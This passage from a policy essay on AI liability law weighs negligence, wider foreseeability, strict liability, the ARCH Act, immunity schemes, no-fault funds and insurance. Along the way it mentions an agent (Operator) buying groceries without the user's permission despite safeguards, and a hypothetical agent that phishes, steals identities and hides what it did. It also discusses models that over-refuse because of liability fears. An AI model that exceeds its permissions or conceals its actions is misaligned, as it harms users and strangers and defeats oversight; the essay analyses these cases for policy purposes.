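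Both rules produce the same care, but they affect sales differently. If a household values the agent at only $5 a year more than the other costs of supplying it, a developer under negligence makes the sale because it bears only $3 of the $7 that care and accidents cost together. Under strict liability, it bears the full $7 and would have to charge more than the household would pay. This difference matters most when the victims are neighbours or strangers, because customers who understood the danger to themselves would already allow for it in what they were willing to pay.

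Now suppose that courts call the fires unforeseeable. The developer owes nothing whether or not it adds the step, so it skips the step to save $3, and the victims bear the full $10 of harm. Widening foreseeability would restore the incentive to add the step, which prevents $6 of harm for $3. The victims would still bear the remaining $4, and the sale that did more harm than good would still go ahead.

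### Leaving the courts to adapt the present law

The best reason to keep the present law is that AI is too varied for a single rule. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, contrasts a treadmill that uses AI with an AI demolition robot. He argues that negligence and product liability have long worked for new technology, and that no theory of tort law justifies a separate rule for harm just because AI caused it. For potential catastrophes, he prefers legislation specific to the field.

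In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey also think existing principles can handle much of the black box problem. A court can ask whether a company acted reasonably, or whether its design was defective, without knowing how the system reached a decision. But they want different rules for different uses of AI, including strict liability for some.

Courts can adapt the law only in the cases they decide, and cases can take a long time to decide. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) describes the 2025 verdict in *Benavides* as the first in which an American jury held a carmaker liable for an Autopilot crash. The crash had happened six years before the verdict, and *Garcia* never reached a jury.

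Still, neither case needed a new foreseeability rule to get as far as it did. Waiting is reasonable in states whose judges already describe risks broadly, but much less so where a judge can end a case by describing the risk narrowly, because those cases will produce few rulings on what a careful developer should do.

### What wider foreseeability would leave unchanged

A court could adopt a broad foreseeability test such as Abungu's without deciding how dangerous AI is in general. The reform is therefore fairly modest, and it preserves the incentive to take care. But a plaintiff who proves that the harm was foreseeable could still lose the case.

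Even when a harm was foreseeable, the plaintiff's own conduct can prevent recovery. Haykel notes that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault can recover nothing. Most other states bar plaintiffs whose share of the fault reaches about half. He gives the example of a journalist who logged OpenAI's agent Operator into his grocery account. The agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. In a similar case with a larger loss, OpenAI could concede that the mistake was foreseeable but blame the user for giving the agent access.

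Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, makes a more basic objection. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all, and wider foreseeability would not by itself change that.

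Ramakrishnan thinks this understates what negligence law can do. He agrees that few judges would let a jury blame a lorry driver for taking a longer route because it was prettier, but he thinks this is because society has accepted driving, whereas it has not accepted the release of AI systems that may do serious harm. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, in which Lord Reid said that if cricket cannot be played somewhere without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

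Ramakrishnan is probably right that a jury could condemn the release of a very dangerous model. But strict liability has an advantage in the case of the household that gains only $5 from the home agent. The product is worthwhile for most customers, so releasing it was reasonable, and a jury is unlikely to find that the company was careless to sell the last few thousand copies.

### Strict liability for the most advanced AI

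Weil argues for strict liability partly because AI agents can harm people who aren't customers. Dissatisfied customers can put pressure on a company by switching to a competitor, but a stranger whose identity its agent steals cannot. Weil also argues that liability can work even while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions are worth their cost, whereas a company that expects to pay for accidents has to estimate the risk itself and loses money if it is too optimistic.

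Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would apply strict liability in some cases. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If they proved both, the developer would have to pay, however careful it had been.

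Porcaro (2026) would go further in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, which uses the OpenAI break-ins as its main example. He compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everybody is careful. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. This would spare juries from deciding what careful AI research looks like. But it seems harsh on ordinary users, who could owe the whole cost of an accident they could not have prevented.

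Courts would struggle to reach this result on their own. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an abnormally dangerous activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly not in common use, so the main dispute would be about the risk. But Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread until the activity no longer seems unusual. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for physical injury and property damage, which makes data theft a difficult case.

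### The ARCH Act and open weights

A legislature could remove these obstacles by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the ARCH Act, would do this for developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. Tsalidis (2026) argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that the bill is needed because a single failure could cause more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb.

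Tsalidis's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had "acted unexpectedly". The bill would exempt deployers and users from this liability, though not from other law. This is almost the opposite of Porcaro's position on who should pay.

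The bill would not help the victim of a kitchen fire, and the Hugging Face break-in would probably not meet any of its thresholds. However, the bill adds up deaths across all of a developer's models over twelve months. A family suing over a single suicide could therefore try to rely on it, but the family would apparently have to prove that the company's models had caused at least 99 other deaths in the same period.

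The rule on open weights reintroduces foreseeability. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from that model, or any model derived from it, for five years after the release. Developers know that people remove safeguards, so much of the likely misuse would count as foreseeable. A developer could still argue that a use nobody had imagined was unforeseeable.

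The bill's general rule has neither of these limits. If the open-weights clause replaces the general rule for published models, a developer would have a perverse incentive to give up control of its model, since doing so could reduce its liability. A court might avoid this by applying both provisions, but the bill doesn't make clear that it should.

### Benefits that developers cannot capture

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that it would make developers pay for all the harm from their models when they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose that the household gains $5 from an agent, and the agent also gives other people $3 of benefit for which nobody pays the developer. The sale should go ahead because it is now worth $8 and costs $7, but a strictly liable developer would still refuse to make it.

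He thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose models. A model that teaches programming well might help a user become a capable hacker. A developer might also have to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if the decision to answer was unjustified.

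Supporters of strict liability, including Weil, reply that governments can subsidise AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision whether to give a particular answer, because the developer would keep the subsidy and still save money by refusing. A subsidy for each useful answer might work, but it would be hard to administer.

Weil also doubts that liability would stop worthwhile innovation. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still want to invest after paying for the damage, just as factories can pay for their pollution and still make useful goods. This reasonably answers the fear that companies would stop building AI altogether. It is less convincing for the medicine question, because the developer earns little from any one answer but could owe millions for it.

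The argument about lost benefits is therefore strongest for information and for misuse by third parties. It is weaker for an agent that starts a fire or steals from a stranger, because the benefits of running appliances go mostly to paying customers. Ramakrishnan accepts that some strict product liability might be justified for egregious malfunctions. For most other purposes he would keep negligence, extend the duty of care to more kinds of loss and make breach easier to prove.

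### Whether liability deters innovation

The best evidence comes from medicine, where lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American vaccine market. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation programme and limited the companies' liability. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research then flourished, new products appeared and prices partly stabilised. Vaccines are an extreme example of benefits that a manufacturer cannot capture, because each person vaccinated also protects others.

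Liability can also affect companies further along the supply chain. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied medical implants after patients sued the suppliers of the plastics in them. Suppliers withdrew from the market, and patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. In AI, too, many small companies depend on a few suppliers, the model developers. A developer that feared liability for everything its customers built might refuse to supply riskier customers, including those making medical tools.

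But liability can also encourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), an earlier study by the same economists, found less patenting of medical devices in American states that limited malpractice liability. Doctors who face lawsuits have more reason to buy equipment that makes treatment safer. AI developers facing liability might similarly pay more for monitoring and better access controls.

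AI companies have not visibly cut back so far. According to a news report that Ramakrishnan cites, the largest American technology companies were on course to spend over $700 billion on AI in 2026, despite a growing number of lawsuits. This spending makes it hard to believe that a modest widening of foreseeability would stop them, but it doesn't show how they would react to strict liability, which no court has yet imposed on a developer of general-purpose models.

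### Uncertain standards

Companies also complain that they cannot tell what the law expects of them. Haykel agrees that the lack of settled industry standards makes it hard for courts to define reasonable care. A developer unsure of what the law requires may spend too much on precautions or leave out useful features. Wider foreseeability could add to this uncertainty at first, because more cases would reach juries before courts had worked out how broadly to describe a risk.

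Strict liability avoids the question of what a careful developer would have done, and Weil says it also gives companies much the same incentive in every state. But if it covered only abnormally dangerous abilities, it would also be unclear where it applied. Ramakrishnan asks how a court should classify a model that can run a cyberattack by itself, one that can only find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. He thinks a court could separate them only by weighing their risks, much as it would in a negligence case.

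The ARCH Act replaces that judgement with numerical thresholds, which are easier to apply but produce odd results. A developer that caused $900 million in property damage might face an ordinary negligence claim, while one that caused $1.1 billion would be strictly liable. Published safety frameworks seem a better remedy for uncertainty under negligence, because courts can use them to see which precautions other companies thought practical. More of these frameworks exist now than when Haykel wrote in August 2025.

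### Immunity in return for safeguards

Lawmakers could also make the law more predictable by defining adequate care in advance, rather than leaving it to be settled after an accident. Haykel describes two proposals from 2025. California's SB 813 would have let state-licensed private organisations certify AI developers after an audit, giving certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from claims over their systems' errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use the systems. In return, developers would have to publish detailed information about how the systems work and fail.

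The strongest argument for these schemes is that companies would be less afraid of what a test might reveal. An audit also takes place before anyone is hurt, so the auditor judges the precautions without knowing the outcome, which reduces hindsight bias.

However, Haykel points out that private certifiers would depend on developers for their income and might compete by being lenient. An audit could be out of date within months. The schemes would also be voluntary, so the most careless companies could stay out. Operator bought the eggs after OpenAI decided the agent was safe enough for a limited release. If OpenAI had had full immunity, the customer would have borne the loss even if OpenAI could have prevented the error cheaply.

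Haykel suggests narrower protection, such as a cap on damages or immunity only from claims by customers who agreed to use the product. Such immunity would still let strangers sue, and a developer could arrange the terms with its business customers in advance. It is less suitable for consumers, who seldom read contracts or know how often an agent fails.

### No-fault funds

Under a no-fault scheme, an injured person would have to show only that a covered harm had occurred. Twelve American states use a version of this for car accidents, and the federal vaccine injury programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Karnow's Turing Registry was an early proposal of this kind for AI agents.

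A fund would be most useful for frequent, small losses. Nobody would hire a lawyer and an expert witness to recover $31.43, but an administrator could check a payment log and refund the money in a few minutes. Foreseeability would be irrelevant, so the claimant would not have to prove what better testing would have found.

The main danger is that companies might take less care if a common fund paid for their mistakes. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might also leave to avoid subsidising the rest. Charging each company according to its record would reduce both problems, but Haykel notes that nobody yet has enough data on agents' accidents to set the charges accurately. Incident reports would help, though recent state laws mostly require reports about catastrophes.

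Haykel is more optimistic about combining a fund with liability. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the company responsible cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from that company. A similar fund for AI agents could compensate people promptly and leave the dispute about foreseeability to the fund's lawyers and the developer.

### What insurers will cover

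Strict liability works better if developers can insure against it, but insurers have been cautious about covering AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

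The insurers worry mainly that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. House fires are mostly independent, so an insurer can cover many homes and predict the total claims fairly well. If the same model runs in a million homes, one bad update could cause fires in many of them on the same night.

In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurers need to know how the tool performed in tests, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep good records. But these policies suit a business using a customer-service agent better than a developer facing a possible catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is less than a third of the ARCH Act's threshold for property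 damage.

### Harms larger than a company's assets

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the developer would then owe nothing.

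This is an advantage of negligence, but perhaps a small one. For it to matter, the developer would have to expect a jury to clear it after a trillion-dollar disaster. Hindsight bias makes that unlikely, and a broader test of foreseeability would remove one of the developer's other defences.

Insurance is the usual answer. Weil (2024) proposes requiring developers of advanced AI to carry insurance and paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version in which the required cover rises with a model's dangerous abilities and punitive damages address risks that nobody can insure. A company could then owe punitive damages after a small accident that showed it had risked a much larger one.

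Such a rule would make a developer pay for recklessness while it still had money. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and some disasters may come without a smaller accident first. Compulsory insurance would also stop developers from releasing models they could not insure. Weil might consider that sensible for a very dangerous model, but it would give insurers a lot of power over which models reach the public.

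Insolvency can be a problem even when losses are far below a trillion dollars. When Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, its chief executive cited legal difficulties among the causes, according to CBS News. Under any of these rules, someone with a strong claim against a small developer may recover little unless the developer has insurance or is backed by a fund.

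### Ramakrishnan's limits on tort law

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best foundation for tort law in this field, but does not think tort law is enough to govern AI. Besides discouraging companies from investigating risks, tort law could make a company in trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer learns it has caused a disaster and will probably go bankrupt when the victims' cases finish. It has little left to lose, so it may rush out a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

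He suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they had failed to look for and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. He also suggests making directors personally liable after some catastrophes if the company had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used, so that directors would have something to lose even when the company did not.

Ramakrishnan still doubits that these changes would be enough, and wants independent bodies with legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in a newspaper article that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged, but he now writes that they are emerging.

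Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejected the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. They disagree partly about emphasis, since Weil accepts that compensation after harm occurs has limits and that other policies may have to fill the gaps. Liability seems better suited to ordinary accidents, which happen often enough for companies to learn from them. It is a poor main defence against a single disaster that could ruin the company responsible.

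### When wide foreseeability becomes strict liability

If courts kept widening foreseeability, they could end up imposing strict liability in practice. Agents are known to behave unexpectedly at times, so a court could call any accident foreseeable, treat the developer as having known about it, and conclude that releasing the agent was careless. The developer would then be liable for every accident, though the court would still describe the developer as negligent.

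Something like this happened with consumer products. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. California's highest court let the jury infer carelessness despite the company's evidence of careful inspection. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but objected to courts using negligence to impose "what is in reality liability without negligence". He thought courts should openly hold manufacturers strictly liable, and in 1963 the court did so for defective products.

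A broad test of foreseeability at the duty stage does not by itself lead to this result, because the plaintiff must still prove breach and causation. Treating every accident as proof of inadequate testing would be more dangerous. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine comes closer to that, particularly in the version that makes the developer prove it was careful, but the developer can still win if the jury believes its evidence.

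Strict liability also depends partly on foreseeability. A court considers whether an activity carries a foreseeable risk that care cannot remove under the *Restatement*, and what harm was foreseeable from open weights under the ARCH Act. Both questions concern the general danger of the activity or release. Once a court has answered the relevant question, the developer's care is no defence.

An agent might commit something like a theft once in ten million runs, even though its developer tested it thoroughly, limited its access to money and monitored it after release. A court that defined the category of harm broadly would call the theft foreseeable, but the jury could still find that the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, and the victim would then bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would pay. If juries never accepted evidence of precautions, the wider foreseeability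 rule would also make careful developers pay for every accident, although it is meant to excuse them.
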